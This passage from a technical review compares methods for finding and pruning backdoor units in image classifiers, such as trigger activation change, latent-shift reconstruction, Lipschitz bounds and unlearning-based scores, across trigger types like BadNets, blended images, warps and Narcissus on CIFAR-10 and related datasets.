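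The BadNets row does not support the score, because fine-tuning alone did equally well. The blended-image row is much better evidence, because fine-tuning barely worked there until the method had removed about 1.6% of the channels. Removing more did not help. In a BadNets test, pruning half of the channels left an attack success rate of 4.0% and a clean accuracy of only 65.6%.

Huang and Bu ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks. It left an ASR of 1.3% for the BadNets patch but 99.9% for the blended image, about the same as before the repair. This is what would happen if the outlier test missed the target class. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR of the blended image to 1.1%, so the method does not always fail on triggers that cover the whole image.

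### The smallest shift in the latent layer

Iwahana and colleagues skip the image and search directly for the smallest shift $s$ of the latent outputs $h(x_i)$ that sends every clean image to class $k$. If $w_k$ is the vector of weights that the final classifier uses for class $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top \bigl(s + h(x_i)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i .$$

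Each constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as class $j$ on image $i$. The constraints leave out the classifier's constants, which would add $b_k - b_j$ to each margin. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

With $n$ images and $C$ classes there are $n(C-1)$ constraints, but most of them are redundant. Moving the image's part to the right-hand side gives

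$$(w_k - w_j)^\top s \ \ge\ (w_j - w_k)^\top h(x_i) .$$

The left-hand side is the same for every image, so for each rival class $j$ only the largest right-hand side matters. It belongs to the image on which class $j$ beats class $k$ by the most. A shift that works for this image works for all the others, which leaves $C-1$ constraints. With 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, this reduces the number of constraints from 22,500 to 9. A solution always exists if there are more latent neurons than constraints and the vectors $w_k - w_j$ are linearly independent.

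The solution has a simple form:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda_j\,(w_k - w_j), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0 .$$

On CIFAR-10, nine numbers and the classifier's weights therefore determine the scores of all 512 latent neurons in ResNet-18. This restricts what the method can recover. Take the three neurons from the previous section, whose changes raised the margin by 2.9. The smallest shift with the same effect is a multiple of the weight differences:

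| Neuron | Real change | Weight difference | Reconstructed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.15 |

The reconstruction is about half as long as the real change, gives the most responsive neuron the lowest score, and gets the sign of neuron 3 wrong. For pruning, it has the advantage of ranking neuron 2 first, since that neuron carries the attack.

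Trained networks apparently behave better than this example. Iwahana and colleagues found a strong correlation between the reconstructed shift and the real TAC on CIFAR-10, and good agreement on the top-ranked neurons. This may be because training pulls the latent outputs of each class towards that class's weights, so a trigger that imitates the target class moves them in much the same direction. Iwahana and colleagues argue instead that the latent change must be small because attackers keep triggers small. This is less convincing, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large one in the latent layer, and training rewards the network for assigning triggered images to the target class with high confidence.

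### Finding the target class and removing the backdoor

The program gives one shift per class. Iwahana and colleagues expect the shift for the target class to be unusually short, because training on poisoned examples moves the boundary of that class closer to the clean images. They standardise the lengths and flag a class if its value is below a threshold. The table gives the ranges over six attacks:

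| Dataset | Target class | Next-lowest class | Lowest class in a clean network | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| Traffic signs | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

The target class ranked lowest in all 18 networks, by a clear margin. The threshold is harder to choose, since −2.0 would have raised a false alarm on the clean Tiny ImageNet network. The comparison also included only one clean network per dataset, which is too few to estimate reliably how often false alarms would occur.

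Fine-tuning against this shift, the method that the previous section compared with pruning, minimises the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\,y_i\bigr) + \beta\,\ell\bigl(\text{softmax}(W^\top(h(x_i)+s_p)+b),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $s_p$ is the shift for the flagged class. The first term preserves clean accuracy, the second counters the shift, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The table adds clean accuracy to the average ASRs from that comparison, which used ResNet-18:

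| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% | 2.43% | 93.73% | 92.24% |
| Traffic signs | 98.95% | 2.39% | 94.23% | 93.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.82% | 0.41% | 62.16% | 58.88% |

The worst single result was an ASR of 10.88% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.73%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

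Defences that do not score units sometimes did better. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 2.02% and a clean accuracy of 92.86%, but on traffic signs it left an average ASR of 34.09%. SAU, which fine-tunes against adversarially altered images, reduced ASR to 0.09% on traffic signs but lost more clean accuracy than the latent shift did. The latent shift's main advantage is that it worked reasonably well everywhere.

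It needs enough clean images. With 1% of the traffic-sign training set (eight or nine images per class), the attack success rate fell to zero, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.23% to 70.17%. On CIFAR-10, 1% was enough to keep clean accuracy at 90.64%.

### One class, one layer, one shift

The outlier test assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Because the test uses the mean and standard deviation, it can fail with only two targets. If two of CIFAR-10's ten classes were targets with equally short shifts, neither could be more than $\sqrt{8/2} = 2$ standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of −2.0 would flag neither. The median-based test in Neural Cleanse works with more targets, but Wang and colleagues found that it became unreliable on traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets.

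The reconstruction covers only the latent layer, so it gives no scores for the channels that detect the trigger in earlier layers, where pruning worked best for Wang and colleagues.

Using the same shift for every image also excludes some backdoors, such as the BadNets attack that makes the network classify each digit as the next one. Even with one target class, the shift must be large enough to move the most resistant clean image into that class, so one unusual image can change the scores of all the neurons. The program also allows the shifted outputs to be negative, although a ResNet's latent outputs can't be, because they are averages of ReLU activations.

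### When the substitute works through other units

A search without the trigger can check only whether a substitute changes the network's answer. Many different changes may do that, and the search picks one by its own criterion, such as the smallest mask or the shortest shift. The attacker had no reason to choose the same change. In the Trojan network with the square trigger, the substitute and the real trigger shared few of their top neurons, and pruning disabled only the substitute.

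This does not always happen, since Guan and colleagues pruned almost equally well with real and reconstructed triggers. But a defender cannot tell which case applies, because measuring the overlap requires the real trigger.

Repeating the search after each repair helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in a traffic-sign network, each in a different position but all with the same target class. The first round found and removed only one. After three rounds of searching and retraining, the ASR of all nine was below 5%. But a search that finds nothing more does not prove the network is clean. For example, a mask and a fixed pattern can only cover pixels, so they cannot reproduce a warp, which moves the existing content of each image.

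## Can backdoor units be found from clean inputs or weights alone?

A defender can also do without a substitute trigger and look for marks that poisoned training left on the units themselves. These marks may show in a unit's activations on clean images, in its weights, or in how its weights react to further training. Each of the main scores assumes that backdoor units differ from ordinary ones in one particular way:

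| Score | What the defender needs | Which units look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | Clean images | Units that are barely active |
| Channel Lipschitz bound | Weights only | Units whose weights can greatly enlarge a small change |
| Entropy | The poisoned training set | Units whose activations fall into two groups |
| Batch-normalisation mismatch | Clean images | Units whose stored statistics don't fit clean images |
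| Sensitivity to weight changes | Labelled clean images | Units that cause errors when their weights change slightly |
| Unlearning and recovery | Labelled clean images | Units that hinder relearning of the normal task |
| Weight change | Labelled clean images | Units that change most as the network unlearns the normal task |

### Low activation on clean inputs

Liu and colleagues prune the channels that are least active on clean images, assuming that trigger detectors are dormant on those images. They also describe a "pruning-aware" attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker removes the dormant channels from a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the dormant channels back as decoys. Pruning the least active channels then removes only the decoys. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network on clean images after pruning it. On traffic signs,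 the combination reduced the attacker's success from 99% to 29% for the ordinary attack and from 90% to 37% for the pruning-aware one. Fine-tuning alone worked equally well against the pruning-aware attack, so that result doesn't support scoring channels by their activity on clean images.

Backdoor units can also be active on clean images without any such trick. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) planted six different backdoors in ResNet-18 networks and measured how removing each filter changed the loss on clean and on triggered images. Some filters served both tasks. Pruning the filters that are least active on clean images will tend to leave these "hybrid" filters in place.

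### A bound computed from the weights

The channel Lipschitz score of Zheng and colleagues needs no images at all. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its feature map and the change in the image that caused it. If channel $k$ has the constant $L_k$, then for every image

$$\left\| F_k(x) - F_k(T(x)) \right\|_2 \;\le\; L_k \left\| x - T(x) \right\|_2 .$$

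Averaging both sides over the images gives TAC on the left and $L_k$ times the average size of the trigger on the right. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L2 size of 2.8 for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, so a channel with a constant of 2 could not have a TAC above 5.6. The constant only limits how strongly a channel can respond to the trigger, so a channel with a high constant may still respond weakly.

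The exact constant is too hard to compute, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$L_k^{(l)} \;\le\; \left\| w_k^{(l)} \right\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\bigl(W^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. The ReLUs add nothing to the bound because they never enlarge a change. All channels in a layer share the same product, so ranking them within the layer requires only their own filters.

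Zheng and colleagues score a filter that reads 64 channels through a 3×3 window by arranging its 576 weights in a 64×9 matrix and taking the largest singular value. This score can underestimate how much the filter can enlarge a change in its input. For example, a filter that reads a single channel and has nine weights of 1 scores $\sqrt{9} = 3$, but raising the whole input map by 1 raises the output by 9 everywhere except at the edges. A filter with one weight of 3 and eight zeros gets the same score, though it can enlarge a change at most threefold.

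Batch normalisation needs special treatment because it rescales the filter's output. If $z$ is the weighted sum, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation that the network stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. This step is linear, so Zheng and colleagues fold it into the convolution by multiplying the filter's weights by $\gamma/s$ before they compute the score. Without the folding, the score would depend on an arbitrary scale: doubling a filter's weights also doubles $s$, which leaves the output unchanged.

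Folding also raises the scores of channels that vary little during training. If two channels have identical filters and $\gamma = 1$, but $s$ is 2 for one and 0.1 for the other, folding multiplies their weights by 0.5 and 10 respectively. This probably helps expose trigger detectors, which respond weakly to most training images, but it also raises the scores of channels that respond to rare ordinary features.

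The assumption fails when a channel responds strongly to the trigger without having large weights. Suppose one filter multiplies the output of an earlier trigger detector by 1, and another multiplies the output of an ordinary edge detector by 2. The second filter gets the higher score, even though only the first responds to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues suggest that less unusual bounds may also explain why the clean-label attack needed a carefully chosen cut-off.

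The folding also requires a batch-normalisation layer directly after the convolution. In CIFAR-10 tests by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), the method left an average ASR of 78% on PreAct-ResNet18, which normalises before each convolution instead of after it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, their paper, suggests this order as a reason for the result.

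### Large weights and combined scores

Li, Jiang and Yi also use the size of the weights, but compare it with the filter's usefulness. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the error. A filter with large weights should therefore matter for some task, and if removing it barely affects clean images, that task may be the backdoor. They give each filter a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and minimise

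$$\ell_{\text{clean}}(m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k \|w_k\|_2 ,$$

which switches off large filters that the normal task can do without.

This works less well for the DFST and Lira attacks, whose backdoor filters may have small weights and so resemble filters that do nothing. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore first train the network to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the ordinary filters faster than the backdoor ones.

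*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* combines four measures in one suspiciousness score:

$$\text{spectral norm} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{saliency}}{\text{correlation} \times \text{activation norm}}} .$$

Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the filter's weights, and correlation measures how closely the filter's activation follows that of others in its layer. With ten clean images, the method reduced the ASR of four attacks on CIFAR-10 by more than half and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 7%. However, the score can be undefined for fully dormant filters, which look most suspicious under the *Fine-Pruning* assumption. Their activation norm is zero, and their saliency can be zero too because the ReLU blocks the gradient, so the score becomes zero divided by zero.

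### Entropy and stored statistics

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng and colleagues record the largest weighted sum in each feature map before the ReLU. They assume that in an ordinary unit these values roughly follow one normal distribution, whether or not the images contain the trigger. They also assume that in a backdoor unit the values from poisoned images form a second normal distribution with a clearly different mean.

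Their first score is the differential entropy,

$$h = -\int p(z)\,\log p(z)\,dz ,$$

which they compute after rescaling each unit's values to the same variance. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a unit with two separate groups of values scores lower. They prune units that lie more than $u$ standard deviations below the layer's mean.

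This score requires the poisoned training set, although the defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned. It therefore suits someone who trained a network on suspicious data, but not someone who downloaded a trained network.

For the second case, Zheng and colleagues use the statistics that batch normalisation stores. If the training set was poisoned, the stored mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ describe clean and poisoned images together. The defender computes the same quantities, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, on clean images only and measures the mismatch by the KL divergence between two normal distributions:

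$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

Take a unit whose values on clean images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the trigger raises them by 10. The two scores depend on how many training images the attacker poisoned:

| Share of poisoned images | Entropy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 0 |
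| 1% | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Both signals weaken when the attacker poisons fewer images, and the mismatch weakens faster. A small patch weakens the mismatch further, because the stored statistics include the values at every position of the map, not just the largest one. If the trigger affects one position in 16, poisoning 10% of the images changes 0.6% of the numbers that enter the statistics.

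Ordinary units can also have two groups of values. If a neuron responds only to trucks, and a tenth of the images show trucks, its entropy could be the same as in the last row of the table. The mismatch score avoids mistaking this neuron for a backdoor unit as long as the defender's clean images contain the usual share of trucks. If they don't, the neuron's statistics will differ from the stored ones for a harmless reason.

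The opposite failure occurs when the two groups lie close together. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is why their mismatch score needed more clean images for Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, than for the other attacks. An attacker who controls training could also recompute the stored statistics on clean images before releasing the network, which would remove the mismatch without changing any weights.

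### Sensitivity to changes in a unit's weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang provoke the backdoor by altering the network instead of the image. They change each unit's weights $w$ and constant $b$ by a limited proportion, so that its output becomes

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl((1+\delta)\,w^\top h + (1+\xi)\,b\bigr), \qquad -\varepsilon \le \delta,\ \xi \le \varepsilon ,$$

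where $h$ is the output of the previous layer. They then search for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increase the loss on clean images. In backdoored networks, most of the resulting errors went to the attacker's target class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

Wu and Wang explain this by saying that backdoor units are dormant on clean images. Suppose a unit has $w^\top h = 5$ on a clean image and $b = -5.5$. The sum is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the search can change each term by up to 40%, to 7 and −3.3, which gives an output of 3.7 and may set off the backdoor. But if the terms are 0.1 and −0.2, the output can't rise above 0.02. The explanation therefore works for dormant units in which two large terms nearly cancel, but not for those that receive hardly any input from clean images.

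The method learns a mask for all the units together:

$$\min_{m}\ \Bigl[\alpha\,\ell(m) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\ \ell(m,\delta,\xi)\Bigr].$$

The first term preserves performance on clean images, and the second favours masks under which the altered network still classifies those images correctly. Wu and Wang prune every unit whose final mask value is below 0.2. Batch normalisation would cancel a proportional change to both the weights and the constant, so in networks that use it, Wu and Wang alter and mask $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead.

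The assumption that backdoor units are the sensitive ones holds only for a suitable strength of search. Wu and Wang varied the limit $\varepsilon$ and the number of search steps for the blended-image attack on CIFAR-10:

| Search steps | Units pruned, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | ASR after pruning | Units pruned, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 233 | 0.5% |
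| 2 | 188 | 13.4% | 239 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 281 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 296 | 31.3% |

A weak search misses backdoor units, while a strong one makes ordinary units sensitive too. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the method pruned more with ten steps than with one but left far more of the backdoor, so it must have chosen worse units to prune.

A defender can't see the ASR, so they can't choose the settings this way. Wu and Wang suggest that the defender plant a backdoor, such as BadNets, and tune the balance $\alpha$ on it. They found that a value chosen like this also worked for the blended image.

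### Unlearning the normal task

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), or RNP, first makes the network forget its normal task and then lets it recover. In the unlearning step, training runs in reverse and increases the loss on clean images:

$$\theta_u = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

In the recovery step, the weights stay fixed and the method learns only one mask value per filter:

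$$\min_{m \in [0,1]}\ \ell_{\text{clean}}(m \odot \theta_u).$$

Every mask value starts at 1. The defender then returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose mask values have fallen close to zero.

The unlearning step can change individual weights, but the recovery step is deliberately limited to turning down whole filters. The paper argues that this restriction forces the network to reuse dormant backdoor units to compensate for the clean features it has lost, and that low mask values identify the filters where this happens.

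Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest a simpler explanation. Unlearning on clean images mainly raised the last convolutional layer's activations on triggered images and hardly changed its activations on clean ones. Lin and colleagues infer that the strengthened backdoor units interfere with normal recognition. If so, turning those filters down is an obvious way to recover accuracy.

RNP relies on its masks to distinguish the damage that unlearning does to ordinary filters from the backdoor, and whether they can seems to depend heavily on the settings. Lin and colleagues found that RNP defended poorly with 5% of the training data, so they used 0.5%. Iwahana and colleagues pruned filters with mask values below 0.7 on CIFAR-10, 0.95 on traffic signs and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet, so a filter with a value of 0.5 would be pruned on the first two datasets but kept on the third.

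Lin and colleagues skip the recovery step and score each unit by how much unlearning changed its weights:

$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left| w_{k,i}^{\text{unlearned}} - w_{k,i}^{\text{original}} \right| .$$

NWC stands for neuron weight change. Unlearning stops when clean accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level on CIFAR-10. The method relies on the assumption that the units whose weights change most would also change most if the defender had triggered images and could unlearn the backdoor directly.

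In the backdoored network that Lin and colleagues plotted, units with a high NWC tended to be more active on both triggered and clean images. This is roughly the opposite of what *Fine-Pruning* assumes, so pruning by the two scores would remove quite different units from that network.

Since high-scoring units are active on clean images, removing them also lowers accuracy on those images. When Lin and colleagues set the most-changed weights to zero until the ASR of four attacks was almost zero, clean accuracy fell by about ten points in each case. Their full method, TSBD, takes the top 15% of units, sets only the 70% of their weights that changed most to zero, and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on large gradients. It was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, perhaps because the backdoor units then change less.

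NWC also depends on the arbitrary scale of a filter's weights, which folding removes from the Lipschitz score. If batch normalisation follows a filter, doubling the filter's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so two equivalent filters can get different scores.

### Do these scores pick the same units as TAC?

The evidence for the Lipschitz bound is a scatter plot from one network, a ResNet-18 that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. The plot shows the bound against TAC for the channels in each layer. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels have an extremely high TAC, and most of these also have an unusually high bound.

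Some correlation would appear even without a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues measure TAC after batch normalisation, so the factor $\gamma/s$ multiplies both a channel's response and its bound. Channels with a large factor will tend to score high on both, whatever they detect. The same plot for a clean network would show how much of the correlation this explains. A few extreme channels can also produce a strong correlation even if the others are ordered almost at random, which matters if a defender prunes more than those few.

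Lin and colleagues unlearned each backdoored network once with clean images and once with triggered ones, and compared how much each unit's weights changed. They report a "strong positive correlation" between the two changes for BadNets, the input-dependent trigger, SSBA and the image warp. This supports using clean images in place of triggered ones for unlearning. But the correlation is not with TAC, so it does not show that the units whose weights change most are those that respond most to the trigger.

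Two papers compare several scores with TAC by measuring TAC coverage. Lin and colleagues treated TAC as the ground truth and found that NWC had the highest coverage at every share of units, ahead of clean activation, the Lipschitz bound, adversarial neuron pruning and RNP. Iwahana and colleagues compared scores on three datasets. They describe RNP as relatively stable among the earlier methods. For small shares of units, its coverage was high on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but low on Tiny ImageNet. Their own reconstruction of TAC had high coverage on all three datasets.

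Each paper's own method came first in its tests. The papers seem to disagree about which earlier method is best, since Lin and colleagues put NWC ahead of RNP everywhere, while Iwahana and colleagues found RNP the best of the earlier methods. The two groups used different networks and RNP settings, so both results could be correct.

The design of Iwahana and colleagues' comparison also favours their method, because the comparison is limited to the latent layer, the layer their method reconstructs. RNP and adversarial neuron pruning choose masks for the whole network. If switching off one trigger detector in an early layer is enough to stop the attack, they can do that and leave the masks of all the latent neurons at 1. The order of the latent neurons is then arbitrary, and the coverage is no better than chance even though the backdoor has been removed.

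### Is agreement with TAC the right test?

RNP's own results show how loosely coverage and removal can be connected. These are the averages over six attacks in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments:

| Dataset | Coverage for small shares | Clean accuracy lost | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High | 0.2 points | 62.7% |
| Traffic signs | High | 6.6 points | 14.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low | 8.4 points | 11.2% |

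RNP removed the backdoor most effectively on the dataset where it agreed least with TAC, possibly because the cut-off mattered more than the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the network lost almost no clean accuracy, which suggests that RNP pruned few useful channels and perhaps few channels overall. Even a good ranking cannot remove a backdoor if pruning stops too early. On Tiny ImageNet, heavier pruning may have removed the backdoor along with many useful channels. Coverage does not depend on the cut-off, so it can't distinguish these cases.

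As noted earlier, pruning by Iwahana and colleagues' own score also left much of the backdoor on CIFAR-10, despite its high coverage.

Whether agreement with TAC matters depends on what the score is for. TAC is a sensible standard for a researcher who wants to know where a network processes the trigger, because it measures how units respond. A defender needs to find the units that contribute most to the backdoor, and even a proxy that matched TAC perfectly would measure response rather than contribution.

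Some papers use contribution as the standard instead. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by how much its removal reduces the backdoor loss, which is the network's error on triggered images with their true labels:

$$\alpha_k = \ell_{\text{bd}}(\text{full network}) - \ell_{\text{bd}}(\text{network without unit } k).$$

They report that this quantity correlates highly with both of their scores. Li, Jiang and Yi use a similar measure. They remove a filter and measure how much the loss rises on triggered images with the attacker's labels. Both measures test one unit at a time, so they can miss units that can substitute for each other.

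Another way to judge a score is to put it into an existing defence and leave everything else unchanged. Lin and colleagues did this with *Fine-Pruning*, replacing average activation with NWC. On CIFAR-10, the change lowered the ASR for most of the eight attacks and had little effect on clean accuracy. This is better evidence for NWC than its coverage, because the test measures what a defender cares about and only the score changed. Adding a version that prunes by the real TAC would also test TAC. If pruning by NWC removed more of the backdoor than pruning by TAC, disagreement with TAC would be no reason to reject a proxy.

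## How does reliability depend on the trigger?

Zheng and colleagues introduced TAC with a BadNets patch, which seems to be the easiest kind of trigger to locate. The patch has the same pixels in the same place in every poisoned image, and ordinary images rarely contain it. A network can therefore recognise it with a few units that do little else, and switching those units off barely lowers clean accuracy.

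There is less reason to expect such specialised units for other triggers. A blended picture covers the whole image, so it also changes the edges and textures that ordinary units respond to. A warp adds no new content for a unit to detect, and an input-dependent trigger has no fixed pattern. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images show the target class, so the network may learn the trigger as one more feature of that class. All of these backdoors could rely on units that ordinary classification also needs. Pruning such a "hybrid" unit removes its normal function along with its part in the backdoor.

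*FaceHack* (2020) used facial characteristics, such as a smile or arched eyebrows, as triggers, and these produced peaks in the activations of several latent neurons. A detection method that looks for one responsible neuron would miss these backdoors.

Later measurements only partly fit these expectations. The warp, for instance, is often one of the easiest triggers to remove by pruning.

### Activations under eleven triggers

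*UNIT* compares eleven attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks' triggers include a patch, a warp, an input-dependent pattern, a simulated glass reflection and an Instagram filter. For each network, the paper uses SHAP, which estimates contributions based on Shapley values, to select the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that matter most on triggered inputs. It then reduces these neurons' activations on clean and triggered inputs to a few dimensions and plots them.

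Triggered inputs produced much higher activations than clean inputs in all eleven backdoored networks, but not in the clean network. However, the clean network was tested only with the BadNets patch. A filter that recolours the whole image might shift activations even in a network without a backdoor, so the control does not cover most of the other triggers. Because of how the neurons were chosen, the result shows only that each backdoor has some neurons that respond strongly, not how many there are or whether they are necessary for processing ordinary images.

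The same paper's defence provides better evidence. It caps the activation of every neuron at a limit learned from clean images, which mainly affects unusually high activations. Across 14 attacks, this reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.8%. Most of these backdoors therefore depend on unusually high activations, whatever the trigger looks like. The highest remaining ASR was 15.0%, for Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make the latent outputs of clean and triggered images similar.

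Some triggers raise activations further above the normal range than others. When the researchers capped every neuron at 3.5 standard deviations above its clean mean, the backdoor for DFST, a trigger that gives images a sunlit look, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. Lowering the cap to 1.5 standard deviations reduced the ASR to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Learning a separate cap for each neuron achieved the same ASR with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. So in some neurons, the activations that DFST causes must overlap with the normal range, and no single cutoff in standard deviations separates the two in every neuron.

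The backdoor with the reflection trigger was hard to prune. As RNP removed more filters, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, which the paper attributes to neurons that serve both tasks. Capping left an ASR of 6.6% and a clean accuracy of 91.4%. If the paper is right, pruning would fail even if a score correctly identified the units behind this backdoor. But a poor ranking by RNP would produce the same pattern, and only pruning by TAC could distinguish the two explanations.

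### Pruning results for nine triggers

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) used Zheng and colleagues' formula to compute TAC for the 512 channels just before the final classifier of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, backdoored networks had much higher values than clean ones, and a few channels stood out from the rest.

They then tried to remove the backdoors using four of the proxy scores from the previous section. The table shows the ASR after each attempt. Every attack in the table had an ASR of at least 97% beforehand. The clean-activation method includes fine-tuning.

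| Trigger | Clean activation | Sensitivity to weight changes | Lipschitz bound | Unlearning and recovery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent (IAB) | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Image warp (WaNet) | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Fewer colours (Bpp) | 18.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 33.9% |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 93.6% | 24.4% | 0.4% | 33.6% | 38.0% |
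| Blended image | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial pattern (AdvDoor) | 98.7% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 66.1% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 84.5% |

The averages in the middle of the table are misleading. For the blended image, two scores removed nearly all of the backdoor and one removed nothing, so the average of 39.7% does not mean that pruning usually removes a bit more than half of it. Only Narcissus resisted all four scores. Adap-Blend fell to 1.6% under unlearning and recovery, but clean accuracy also fell by 14 points, so pruning probably removed many useful channels.

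The patch was harder to remove than the warp or the input-dependent pattern, contrary to the argument at the start of this section. Xu, Koffas and colleagues suggest that a trigger which barely changes the pixels needs more influential features inside the network to change the answer. To look for such features, they used a learned mask to separate the latent features that support the correct class from the rest. The remaining features pushed the network strongly towards wrong answers in networks with the warp, the input-dependent pattern or the reduced colours, but much less in those with AdvDoor, Narcissus or Adap-Blend. This matches the table, where the first three attacks average below 8% and the other three above 44%.

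But faintness can't be the whole explanation, because the AdvDoor and Narcissus triggers are faint too. Whether the trigger resembles the target class probably matters more. A warp is not evidence for any class, so the network has to learn a new link between the warp and the target class, and that link may show up as a few prominent units. AdvDoor and Narcissus exploit features that networks already associate with the target class, so their backdoors can use existing units and training has less to add.

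### The same triggers in other experiments

Two other papers tested some of the same triggers with the same scores, also on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table compares the ASR after pruning by clean activation (with fine-tuning) and by sensitivity to weight changes.

| Trigger | Score | Iwahana and colleagues | Xu, Koffas and colleagues | *UNIT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clean activation | 100% | 71.7% | 3.5% |
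| Patch | Sensitivity | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Blended image | Clean activation | 14.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | Sensitivity | 91.1% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Image warp | Clean activation | 0.8% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Image warp | Sensitivity | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Input-dependent | Clean activation | 0.3% | 1.2% | 82.2% |
| Input-dependent | Sensitivity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 5.5% |

The warp ended below 5% in all six tests. Each of the other triggers survived at least one test, and the blended image ended between 0.3% and 100%. Some of this spread may come from differences between the attacks. Xu, Koffas and colleagues blended random noise, rather than a picture, into the images, and they poisoned 5% of the training set, whereas the other two papers poisoned 10%. The defences' settings also differed.

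Even the warping trigger is not easy for every score. Pruning by unlearning and recovery left an attack success rate of 3.2% in Xu, Koffas and colleagues' network but 87.8% in Iwahana and colleagues'. A result for one trigger in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how the same score will do against a similar trigger in another paper.

### Does TAC fail on Narcissus, or only the proxies?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also pruned by TAC itself, a comparison missing from the papers in earlier sections. They zeroed the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and tried a range of thresholds. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, some threshold gave a low ASR and a high clean accuracy. They conclude that pruning the prominent channels works against all of their baseline attacks. Narcissus is one of the twelve baselines, so the 84.5% in the table most likely reflects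 a failure of the proxy scores, not of TAC.

This is the most direct evidence so far that units with a high TAC also contribute to a backdoor, and it covers several kinds of trigger. The test is lenient, though, because Xu, Koffas and colleagues could see the ASR at every threshold, which a defender could not do. The result also applies to the top channels as a group, so some of them may respond strongly without contributing to the backdoor.

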